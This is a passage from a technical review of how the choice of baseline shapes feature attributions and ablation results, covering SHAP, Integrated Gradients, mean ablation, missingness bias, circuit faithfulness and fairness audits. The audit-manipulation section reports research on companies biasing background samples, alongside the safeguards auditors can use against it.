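The background sample probably also made the averaged scores poor predictors of direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each latent's signed score over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, that average is the latent's weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 sentences and its mean in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign mostly due to chance. In the linear case, the averaged scores correlated with the direction of the effects at −0.05, compared with 0.41 for the probe's weights alone. Scores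 for individual sentences are not subject to this cancellation between positive and negative values, and in the ablation tests they predicted direction better than the averages did.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed, either adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleting the only emotional word from a sentence. They then checked how often a latent that had changed received a higher SHAP score than a randomly chosen one. The rate was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. The deletions did affect GPT-2's output, shifting its preference between the two test words in the expected direction in 77% of cases.

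Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents, but the baseline may also explain the result. Deleting a word is likely to switch off the latents that responded to it, and about 87% of latent activations in these data are already zero. A latent that has just switched off therefore looks like the many inactive ones and scores close to zero. Using the original sentence as the baseline would reveal the change but, as they point out, make the test circular, because the scores would then be proportional to the changes they are meant to detect.

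### Matching the estimate to the intervention

Guo and colleagues got much better predictions by estimating the effect of exactly the intervention they went on to perform. Write H for the activations, F(H) for the model's output and Δ(H) for the change that the intervention makes to H. Their estimate is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\bigr]$$

This is attribution patching averaged over prompts. The estimate depends on the replacement value through Δ, which covers every position that the intervention changes. It uses the gradient of the output that the researcher will measure, so the estimate and the test have the same baseline, output and positions.

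They compared these estimates with predictions from linear probes trained on a latent's activation at the end of the prompt. The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign, as a percentage of the single-latent ablations that had any effect.

| Model | Gradient estimate | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 35 |

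The probes score below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. A probe that reads only the last position predicts zero effect for a latent that is never active there, even if the latent matters earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no effect for about a third of the latents tested, although the gradient estimates were larger.

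Gradient estimates become less reliable as the change to a latent grows. For small increases, the median ratio between the real effect and the estimate was almost exactly 1. When the increase equalled the latent's highest observed activation, the estimate still nearly always had the right sign. At five times that size, most estimates were off by more than half.

The contrast with Xie and Al-Moubayed's results suggests that gradients work well when they describe the right intervention, but the comparison is not controlled because the two studies used different tasks and outputs. Accurately predicting single ablations also does not solve the problem of substitutes, because when two heads can replace each other, the correct predicted effect of ablating either one alone is zero.

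### Testing whether effects add up

How much this matters for latents depends on how often their combined effect differs from the sum of their individual effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this on three language models and six tasks. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents by subtracting their contributions, which is a zero baseline that keeps the reconstruction error. They fitted a sum of individual effects to the outputs from 256 subsets and used it to predict the outputs from 128 others.

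The sum ranked the new subsets almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of latents raised this to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 combinations of model and task. The sum left a median of about 2% of the variation unexplained for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, one of the more additive cases, but would leave a third unexplained for two heads that can replace each other.

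Ma and colleagues show that adding up the effects of individual latents works well when each effect already reflects many different coalitions. This does not justify ablating latents one at a time. When every subset is equally likely, a latent's best-fitting effect is the average amount it adds across all subsets of the others. For two features, this average equals the Shapley value, so each of two interchangeable heads would get 0.5, whereas ablating one head at a time gives each zero.

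The sum was much less accurate for steering, in which a researcher adds directions to the activations to change a model's behaviour. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, it ranked combinations of steering directions with a correlation of 0.587. Adding pair terms raised the correlation to 0.779.

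## How a baseline carries bias into the result

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both divide up the gap between the actual output and the output at the baseline. If the baseline is slanted, the scores are too, and in a linear model the slant passes straight through. Take a feature with value x and weight w. Its attribution is w(x − b) with baseline b, so moving the baseline to b′ changes the attribution by

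$$w(x - b') - w(x - b) = w(b - b')$$

The error doesn't depend on the feature's own value. If b should have been 50 and a poor sample put it at 45, a feature with a weight of 0.1 scores 0.5 too high on every input, and averaging over more inputs doesn't reduce the error. The same formula covers a random sample of baselines, with the sample's mean in place of b. Because the error shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount, it doesn't affect how inputs rank on that feature. It can change how features rank on a single input, since each feature's score shifts by a different amount.

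A nonlinear model can behave just as simply. If it passes each feature through its own curve q and adds up the results, the change is q(b) − q(b′), again the same for every input. Interactions between features complicate matters. Suppose the output is xy. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both give x a score of (x − x′)(y + y′)/2, where x′ and y′ are the baseline values. The baseline of y therefore affects the score of x:

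| Input (x, y) | Score of x, baseline (1, 0) | Score of x, baseline (1, 2) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| (5, 4) | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The score of x rose by half even though its baseline did not change, and the size of the increase differed across inputs. Subtracting a constant can correct for a biased baseline in a linear model, but not in this one, because the error varies with the input.

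### Baselines taken from different groups

Two loan applicants each earn $50,000. The average income is $60,000 in the first applicant's group and $40,000 in the second's, and the model gives income a weight of 0.1 per $1,000. If each income is measured against the average for the applicant's own group, the incomes score −1 and +1, which looks like unequal treatment even though the model treats the applicants identically. Any shared baseline would give both incomes the same score, such as 0 for a baseline of $50,000 or +1 for a baseline of $40,000.

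In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) test for credit models that reach the same decision about similar people from different groups but for different reasons. Among people with the same recorded outcome, they pair each applicant with the person from the other group whose financial features, such as income and debt, are most similar. Then they compare the pair's Integrated Gradients scores. Both people get the same baseline, which is the average of everyone who shares the first applicant's group and outcome.

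Their consistent-baseline theorem says what this achieves. Let the two people have values x and x̃ for some feature, and suppose the gradient for that feature stays close to a constant w along both paths from the baseline. With a shared baseline, the difference between their scores is approximately

$$w(x - \tilde{x})$$

and the baseline has cancelled. With separate baselines b and b̃, the difference is

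$$w(x - \tilde{x}) + w(\tilde{b} - b)$$

For the two applicants, the first term is zero and the second is 0.1 × (40 − 60) = −2, which accounts for the whole gap between −1 and +1. The extra term can also reverse the ranking of two people. In Popoola and Sheppard's example, one person earns 60 in a group that averages 50, and the other earns 62 in a group that averages 55. With separate baselines, the first person receives a credit of 10 units of income and the second receives 7, although the second earns more.

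The theorem assumes more than a smooth model. It uses one gradient, w, for both people, so it covers only the case in which the model already weighs the feature the same way for both. It shows that a shared baseline won't create a false difference there. It doesn't show that a shared baseline will reveal a real one. Suppose the model gives income a weight of 0.1 for the first applicant and 0.3 for the second:

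| Baseline | Scores if both weights are 0.1 | Scores if the weights are 0.1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| own group's average, 60 and 40 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +3 |
| shared, 50 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| shared, 40 | +1 and +1 | +1 and +3 |

A shared baseline of 50 hides the unequal weights completely, because both applicants earn exactly 50. For the same reason, a black baseline gives a black pixel no attribution. To check whether the weights differ, an auditor needs a shared baseline some distance from both applicants' incomes, or several shared baselines.

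The baseline also affects Popoola and Sheppard's summary score. They scale each person's list of attributions to length 1, so that only the proportions count, and take half the distance between the two lists. The score is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for opposite ones. Suppose a linear model has two features, both with weight 1, and two people are at (51, 10) and (50, 11). The model treats them alike. With a shared baseline of (50, 10), their attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the score is 0.71. With a baseline of (40, 0), their attributions are (11, 10) and (10, 11), and the score is 0.05. Popoola and Sheppard accept that differences between matched people leave some residue in the score, and argue that the closeness of the match limits it. But the match is equally close in both cases here, and the score is higher in the first because the people are nearer to the baseline. This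 matters when the baseline is a group average, which lies in the middle of the group.

The experiments compare ordinary neural networks, networks trained with five existing fairness methods, and a network trained to lower the new score directly. A lower score means more consistent explanations.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Network trained on the score |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.56 | 0.21 |
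| Adult Income | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| US mortgage applications, 2024 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Synthetic data | 0.29 | 0.28 |

For the mortgage data, the paper's text gives 0.26 after training, but its results table gives 0.159. The existing fairness methods either barely changed the score or raised it. On German Credit, with three of these methods, around 90% of people received the same prediction as their match but through different reasoning, compared with 68% for the ordinary network and 17% for the network trained on the score.

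The results show that training can make these explanations more alike, usually with a modest loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence that the original differences were discrimination. In the synthetic data, the correct labels depend only on financial features, which Popoola and Sheppard generated independently of group. The ordinary network ranked cases almost perfectly and still scored 0.29, so much of that figure probably comes from ordinary differences between matched people. Matching also ignores non-financial features, such as education in the Adult data, but the comparison of attributions includes them. No experiment compares a shared baseline with separate ones, so the size of the extra term on real data is unknown.

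### When a group baseline is the right one

A group average is still a legitimate baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that the reference inputs are part of the question being asked, and that whoever wants the explanation should choose them deliberately. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all essays.

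They show how much the choice of baseline matters with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, high enough for a refusal. When the baseline was all applications, whose average risk was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When the baseline was only accepted applications, whose average risk was 0.05, the same features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first set of attributions would conclude that these three features had nothing to do with the refusal. The eight versions of the Shapley value in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* include this kind of comparison with cases that got a particular output.

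On this view, the two loan applicants' scores of −1 and +1 are both correct. The first applicant earns less than is typical for their group, and the second earns more than is typical for theirs. But the difference between the scores does not measure a difference in treatment, because each score is relative to a different group.

Even if that reply justifies each score, it doesn't justify every use of one. Suppose someone in the second group earns 45, and the bank refuses the loan partly because its successful applicants earn 70 on average. The applicant's income scores +0.5 against the group's average of 40, but −2.5 against the average for successful applicants. A letter saying "your income counted in your favour" would be true of the first comparison but useless to someone trying to get a loan.

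### Blanked regions that push towards a class

A baseline can also favour certain answers, an effect that Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, they blacked out square patches of photographs and recorded the classifiers' predictions. The predictions of ResNet-50, their main example of a convolutional network, shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle or a jigsaw puzzle, depending on which patches they removed.

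Lost information can't explain why the network changed its answers, because it often did so even when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its wrong answers had little to do with what remained visible. The network was apparently responding to the black squares themselves, which form a grid that looks something like a crossword.

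Suppose an image has nine patches, only one of which matters, adding 3 to the score for "flatworm", and each black square that replaces a patch lowers that score by 0.5. The important patch then receives an attribution of 3.5, and each of the other eight receives 0.5 even though it contains only background. The black squares account for 4.5 of the total of 7.5. The ranking of the patches stays the same here because every square has the same effect, but it can change if the effect depends on the pattern the squares form.

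Jain and colleagues explained ResNet-50's predictions with LIME, using eight different colours for the removed patches, and compared the patches ranked most important under each pair of colours. The explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. Replacing patches with the average colour of the dataset or with random colours produced much the same bias as black. Blurring produced less bias, but it also removed less information, since people could still roughly make out what a completely blurred image showed.

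This bias is much smaller in vision transformers. They cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The attention layers combine however many tokens they receive, so Jain and colleagues could remove a patch by leaving out its token and didn't need a colour to replace it. This doesn't work in a convolutional network, because its filters slide across a complete grid of pixels. Leaving out a token is closer to real absence than anything possible for a neuron, because the next layer's sum always needs a number in the neuron's place. With half the patches removed, the vision transformer's predictions stayed spread evenly over the classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

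The ability to drop tokens is only part of the explanation. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer instead, it was more biased than with dropped tokens but still much less biased than ResNet-50. They suggest that attention lets a network concentrate on some regions and ignore others. This is plausible, but their experiments compare whole networks and so don't isolate attention as the cause. Training also matters. A ResNet-50 trained on images with half their patches blacked out lost most of the bias. As with dropout, though, this training produces a different network from the one someone wanted to explain.

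A less biased baseline can still bias the result. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) tested a vision transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. When black patches covered irrelevant regions, the model changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with random parts removed.

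That measure is harder to interpret when one class means that nothing is wrong. If a patch hides the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, so some drift towards it is correct. Missing evidence doesn't justify a drift towards "crossword puzzle" in the same way. Sridhar and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the test without covering the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, and they still found the drift.

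Their remedy leaves the network alone and adjusts its output. If z is the list of scores that the network gives the classes, the corrected list is Wz + c. They fit W and c so that the corrected prediction on an input with parts removed matches the original prediction on the complete input. Fitting a separate W and c for each proportion removed works better. Across medical images, medical questions and tables of patient data, the correction consistently reduced the bias and often did at least as well as retraining the network.

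The correction gives a sensible result when nothing of the input is left. In that case z is always the same, so the best fit predicts each class as often as the network does on complete inputs, which is close to Hentschel's neutral prediction. But with the correction applied, the attributions describe the network and its correction together. The uncorrected output shows what the network itself does with a black patch.

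Built-in support for missing values does not guarantee neutrality either. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, accepts blank entries, but leaving entries blank produced more bias than filling them with the average on two of the three medical tables that Sridhar and colleagues tested.

### Background samples chosen to hide something

In the cases so far, nobody meant to mislead, but a company under audit might. Merrick and Taly prove that scores from random baselines are averages over the sample, so whoever chooses the sample also sets the weights in that average.

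The composition of the baseline sample alone can bias a feature's score. In one example, a removal firm's model relies only on sex, recommending every man and no woman, and 90% of applicants are men. For a male applicant, replacing "male" with the value from a random applicant changes the recommendation one time in ten, so being male scores 0.1. With the same model, it scores 0.5 against a sample that is half women and 0 against a sample of only men.

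An auditor can block this trick by fixing the groups, for example by explaining women's results against a background made up only of men. For this model, sex then scores −1 whichever men are in the background. In any linear model, the choice of men likewise makes no difference, because sex's score is w(0 − 1), which doesn't depend on the other features. But if sex interacts with other features, its score depends on which men the company supplies. Suppose the company recommends only men who are good at lifting, so the output is the product of the two features. For a woman who is good at lifting, sex scores −1 against a man who is also good at lifting and −0.5 against a man who isn't.

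*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows that a company can exploit the choice of baseline without changing its model. In its scenario, an auditor already knows that the model gives one group worse results on average, and the company says that legitimate features explain the gap. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features, but the company supplies only a sample of its records, for privacy reasons. It draws one group's records honestly but picks the other group's, which serve as the baseline (or "background"), so that the sensitive feature gets a small score while the model's outputs on the sample still look typical.

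Experiments tested the attack on four public datasets with neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, using samples of 200 records. It typically cut the sensitive feature's score by about 90% on two of the datasets and by about half on the other two. In one example with census data, gender went from having the most negative score to sixth place. Drawing many samples honestly and keeping the most favourable one reduced the score much less in the same time.

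The auditor in these experiments used two statistical tests to compare the model's outputs on the sample with its outputs on the full data, and the tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation. The company could avoid detection by running the same tests first and keeping only samples that were likely to pass. The tests also compared only outputs, and a model can give two people the same output for different reasons. Laberge and colleagues' method handles one sensitive feature at a time and applies to random baselines, not to conditional Shapley values.

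Small samples make such selection easier to hide, because results already vary a lot between small random samples. Merrick and Taly used 100 random references to explain a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in an hour. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the time of day ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set, it ran from 0 to 5. Laberge and colleagues note that several tools in the SHAP software cut larger background datasets to 100 rows by default. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation but does not detect selection, since a hand-picked sample can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

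Advice on how to resist this comes from a neighbouring problem. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, study companies that choose or alter records to make a model's decisions look fair. The measure at stake is the disparate impact ratio, which divides the rate of favourable decisions in the less favoured group by the rate in the other. Regulators often look for at least 0.8. Lafargue and colleagues searched for the highest ratio that a dishonest sample could show while passing seven statistical tests:

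| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected, sample of 10% | Highest undetected, sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| US census, income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Bank account fraud (generated data) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| US census, public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | none above the true ratio |

Larger samples left less room for deception on all seven datasets in the study, though on three of them a 20% sample could still reach the threshold. Combining tests helped because different tests caught different manipulations. Lafargue and colleagues consider a large sample the most effective safeguard. They also recommend that auditors use several tests, keep the right to see the full data or request more of it, and avoid letting the company pick the sample.

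They did not study SHAP, but the advice should apply to it too, because both kinds of manipulation depend on controlling the sample. In a SHAP audit, the auditor would pick row numbers at random and ask for those rows. The company would disclose no more records than before, but could not choose which ones. The auditor can repeat the calculation with fresh rows to see how much the sensitive feature's score changes. The auditor should also compare the sample with the full data on both features and outputs. None of this helps if the company has falsified the full dataset.

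### Mean activations from unrepresentative texts

Mean ablation in a language model also depends on a sample, the texts over which a researcher averages the activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on French text and 0 on English text, and each unit of activation raises some output by 0.5. One researcher averages over a collection that is 1% French, and another over one that is half French.

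| | Mean 0.1 (1% French) | Mean 5 (50% French) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's contribution on a French text | 4.95 | 2.5 |
| Neuron's contribution on an English text | −0.05 | −2.5 |

Both scores fall by 2.45, which is w(b′ − b) with the first mean as b and the second as b′. With the second mean, the neuron appears to matter as much on English text, where it is off, as on French text. A researcher who describes the result as the neuron's effect "compared with ordinary English text" needs to use the first mean, though neither is wrong in itself.

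If the network is linear in the neuron's activation, the shift can be derived by algebra, without an experiment. Merrick and Taly's averaging result also applies to resample ablation if the value function averages outputs, because the proof doesn't depend on whether the features are inputs or activations. Mean ablation runs the network once on the average activation, so the result doesn't hold exactly when the network is nonlinear. In that case, the gradient times the difference between the two means gives a rough estimate of the shift, and the estimate gets worse as the means move apart.

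We can only infer from this evidence how large the problem is in real language models. The experiments on missingness bias and manipulated backgrounds changed inputs, not activations. Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness score of a circuit in GPT-2 small rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, but that result concerns the size of the averaging set, not whether it was representative. Armstrong's edits, which used a mean over Wikipedia passages, provide more direct evidence. Armstrong measured the changes in the models' answers, but attributing those changes to the reference text is an inference.

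Separate baselines created a difference between the two loan applicants that the model did not make, but they can also hide a difference that the model does make. One example is the direction with a projection of 8 on blunt requests and 12 on polite ones. If a researcher computes a separate mean for each kind of request, every projection equals its own mean, so the ablation changes nothing and the direction seems irrelevant to both kinds. With the shared mean of 10, the direction contributes −2w on blunt requests and +2w on polite ones.

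## Testing a baseline and reporting the result

Suppose a model's output is a₁ + 3a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of two neurons. On the input we want to explain, a₁ is 4 and a₂ is 1, so the output is 7. On ordinary text, a₁ stays between 2 and 4 and averages 3, while a₂ is 1 on a fifth of inputs and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.2.

| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a₁ | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
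| Effect of a₂ | 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 | 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4 |
| Output with both replaced | 0 | 3.6 |

The first neuron matters more under zero ablation and the second matters more under mean ablation. Both columns are calculated correctly, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the other ranks the neurons differently. The six checks below help an analyst find out how much a conclusion depends on the baseline, starting with those that take the least work.

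### The output at the baseline

As when choosing a neutral input, the analyst should first check whether the output at the baseline suits the question. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave a ResNet-50 images made entirely of a baseline, such as a plain colour or noise. The network confidently predicted a class for most of them, much as Jain and colleagues' networks classified black patches as crosswords. A baseline that produces a confident prediction is unsuitable if the question calls for a neutral one.

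In research on circuits, the output at the baseline is part of the score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's formula for faithfulness, which measures both the circuit and the full model against the fully ablated model. Suppose the full model scores 3 and the circuit scores 2.7:

| Score of the fully ablated model | Faithfulness of the circuit |
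|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 |
| 2.9 | −2 |

In the last row, ablating everything worsens the model's score by only 0.1, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. A faithfulness score far outside the range from 0 to 1 is a reason to look at the fully ablated model before drawing any conclusion about the circuit.

### Distance from normal activations

Next, the analyst compares the altered activations with ones the network produces by itself. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes this comparison in the language model Gemma 3 using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way, and the ratio of their lengths. Across 3,000 trials, the middle 90% of pairs of unaltered activations had similarities from 0.997 to 1.000 and length ratios from 0.90 to 1.11. The interventions kept the similarity above 0.99 and the ratio between 0.91 and 1.10. Exact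 figures matter because a similarity of 0.992, though close to 1, would fall outside the range for unaltered activations.

The same study has a useful control. The interventions moved activations about equally far at several positions in the text but had their effect at only one, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect.

An intervention fails this check when its values lie far outside the natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) mentions experiments that multiply features by up to 15. It finds that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural activations, but some of these are harmless. The two neurons are an example of the harmless kind. The first is never 0 on ordinary text and the second is never 0.2, so each baseline includes a value that doesn't occur, but this does no harm because the output is a plain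 weighted sum.

Passing the check is weak evidence that an intervention is sound. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) added a pathway to several models so that some interventions gave the right answer by the wrong route, then tested whether distance measures at the point of intervention could detect these cases. It scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that the measure rates a wrong-route case as more abnormal than a genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing. The measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gender, and no higher than 0.62 on any task.

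Checking whether individual units later in the network left their usual range worked much better, scoring 0.82 to 1.00, when the planted pathway pushed units out of that range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one method's successful interventions on subject–verb agreement did. An analyst should therefore check both the units an ablation replaces and the units that respond to it.

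### Scores that add up

Scores from Baseline Shapley or Integrated Gradients should add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. The scores for the two neurons correctly add up to 7 with a baseline of zeros and 3.4 with a baseline of means. A gap usually means the calculation was too coarse. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The gradient at the input would account for only 0.034 of that rise. Measuring the gradient once, halfway along the path, gives 0.41, and averaging five evenly spaced gradients gives 0.95.

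Scores can pass this check under different baselines, as those for x₁x₂² did, and scores that pass may still describe the model inaccurately. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, fit a compact substitute for a model's outputs on coalitions and calculate Shapley values from the substitute. On protein graphs with up to 620 nodes, the sums were off by less than 0.00001. The substitute explained over 80% of the variation in the model's outputs, so individual scores could still be wrong.

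### The same analysis under other baselines

The fourth check repeats the analysis with other reasonable baselines. It fails if the conclusion changes, as the ranking of the two neurons does.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a result that holds under three baselines. It studies a model that sees sums whose answers are all one too high and continues the pattern. Ablating a set of attention heads made the model go back to ordinary addition, with accuracy falling to 0% on the altered sums and rising to 100% on ordinary ones. The three baselines were zeros, means from 100 ordinary sums, and replacement values chosen separately for each prompt.

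One method can outperform another across baselines even when their scores change. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by single ablations identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.603 under zero ablation and 0.753 under mean ablation. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for other ablated heads, scored higher, between 0.941 and 0.974, whether the replacement values were zero, mean, resampled or random Gaussian.

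It helps to keep the features fixed while changing the baseline, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does with sets of attention heads. If the analyst also selects new features each time, either change could explain a different result.

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a failure only if researchers don't name the baseline, or if they present their scores as the only correct ones. They also say that before concluding that two methods conflict, an analyst should check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline and value function, and have small approximation errors.

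### A random set of equal size

If replacing ten features halves a model's accuracy, the analyst should also replace ten random features of the same kind, using the same rule. A similar drop in accuracy would suggest that the replacement values are disrupting the network, or that replacing almost any ten features would have this effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all of its random sets.

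That is a weak test for a circuit that a search selected for its high score. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses a stricter control that shuffles the labels within matched pairs of inputs and repeats the whole search. This shows how good a result the search can produce by chance.

### A case with a known answer

The last check needs a model whose workings the analyst already knows. Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text classifiers in which researchers add a telltale word to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and see whether the method ranks it near the top. A low rank means the method or the baseline has missed a word the model is known to use.

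When a test plants a word in a sentence, the baseline is unusually easy to choose because it can be the same sentence without the word. Real features seldom come with such a comparison. Success can also depend on whether the change adds or removes something. SHAP, for example, detected words inserted into film reviews much better than words deleted from them.

A simpler test replaces the model's weights with random numbers. The scores should change a great deal, since this removes the effects of training. Guided backpropagation, an older way of drawing heatmaps, fails this test. Passing it shows that the scores depend on the model's weights, but reveals little about the baseline.

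### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers often use a deletion test to judge which scores are best. They replace features with a baseline one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and add up the outputs along the way. A low total is better because it means the output fell quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature at the baseline and restores them in the same order, so a high total is better.

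Both tests need a baseline of their own. Here is the deletion test for the two neurons:

| Order of removal | Outputs with zeros | Total | Outputs with means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, then a₂ | 3, 0 | 3 | 6, 3.6 | 9.6 |
| a₂, then a₁ | 4, 0 | 4 | 4.6, 3.6 | 8.2 |

A deletion test favours the feature ranking computed with the same baseline. Deleting features by setting them to zero favours the ranking from zero ablation, and setting them to their means favours the ranking from mean ablation.

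Picard and colleagues prove a similar result for all linear models. When the test replaces features with zero, the best order ranks them by weight times value. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline produces that order, as do three other common methods. When the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the best order depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that saliency, which scores features by their gradients alone, is the best method in this case, but their proof has a sign error. The noise averages ½, so it adds half the feature's weight to the output on average, and the lowest total comes from starting with the smallest weight. Saliency's order would be best if the noise averaged −½. Correcting the error doesn't change their main point, that the best order depends on the replacement.

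They found the same dependence in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on over 2,000 images, and the ranking changed considerably with the baseline. The rankings for a vision transformer were equally unstable.

Insertion rankings were steadier on the ResNet-50, but for the bad reason that about 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images. An image counted as off-distribution if the network's activations for it were far from those for the nearest training image. An insertion test begins with an image that is all baseline, so the method that gets back to a normal-looking image fastest scores highest. About 80% of the deletion score, by contrast, came from images close to normal. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but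 the resulting ranking still depended on the baseline.

Another remedy is to retrain the network after removing the top-scoring features, so that it learns to treat the replacement as uninformative. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though a compute-intensive one. Retraining avoids unfamiliar inputs but, like retraining with dropout, tests a different network from the one under study.

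### A baseline made for one network

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information and keeps images close to the training data. None of the existing baselines they tested did both. Those that removed more information also pushed images further from that data.

Filling the deleted region with realistic content from an image generator does not solve the problem. In one example, a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A deletion test removes the snow first, but the generator fills the hole with more snow, so the input still contains the feature the network relies on.

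Their own baseline is an image found by a search that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This leaves the last layer with only its biases, the constants it adds regardless of the image. The search also keeps the balance of coarse and fine patterns at the dataset average, so that the image looks less like noise. This baseline removed information more efficiently than the others while staying closer to the training data.

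Each network needs its own search, which may not find the best image. The baseline is the same for every photograph, so patches of it never blend in with their surroundings. The method also moves the zero baseline to a later layer without showing that zero is neutral there. Real photographs may never bring all those activations to zero, and at zero the biases alone may favour some classes.

### Comparing scores across baselines

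In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored three methods on 500 ImageNet photographs by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Guided Integrated Gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Kim and Lee's own method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, adds the broad structure of an image before its details.

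| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Switching the baseline from a black image to a blurred one nearly doubles the score of Integrated Gradients. But the guided method does best with the mean and the spectral method with zero, so blurring is not the best baseline in general. The choice of baseline also changes the ranking of the methods. For example, the guided method comes first with the mean baseline and last with the blurred one.

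Two baselines can also get similar scores but produce very different explanations. Stiller and colleagues compared zero and mean baselines for a network that predicts how fluid flows through porous material. Integrated Gradients had a faithfulness score of 0.951 with zeros and 0.987 with means, where 1 is perfect. Yet the reference attributions for the two baselines had a median correlation of −0.24. A cell with zero permeability blocks the flow, so with the zero baseline most of the credit goes to cells near the point whose prediction is being explained. With the mean baseline, fluid can still pass through a replaced cell, and the credit spreads over the whole field. For a second physical process, the correlation was −0.02. The faithfulness score measures how well attributions predict the network's response to one kind of replacement, so both baselines can score high even when their explanations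 are almost unrelated.

The same distinction matters for Heidari and Rabusseau, who describe their Shapley values as robust to the choice of baseline. On small molecules, their estimates had average cosine similarities to the exact values of 0.997, 0.976 and 0.998 with baselines of means, zeros and ones, respectively. They compared each estimate with the exact values for the same baseline, so these results show that the estimator is accurate under all three baselines, but not whether the exact values are similar across baselines. Even exact values with a high cosine similarity could rank features differently. The two neurons' scores of (4, 3) under one baseline and (1, 2.4) under the other have a cosine similarity of 0.86, but rank the neurons in opposite orders.

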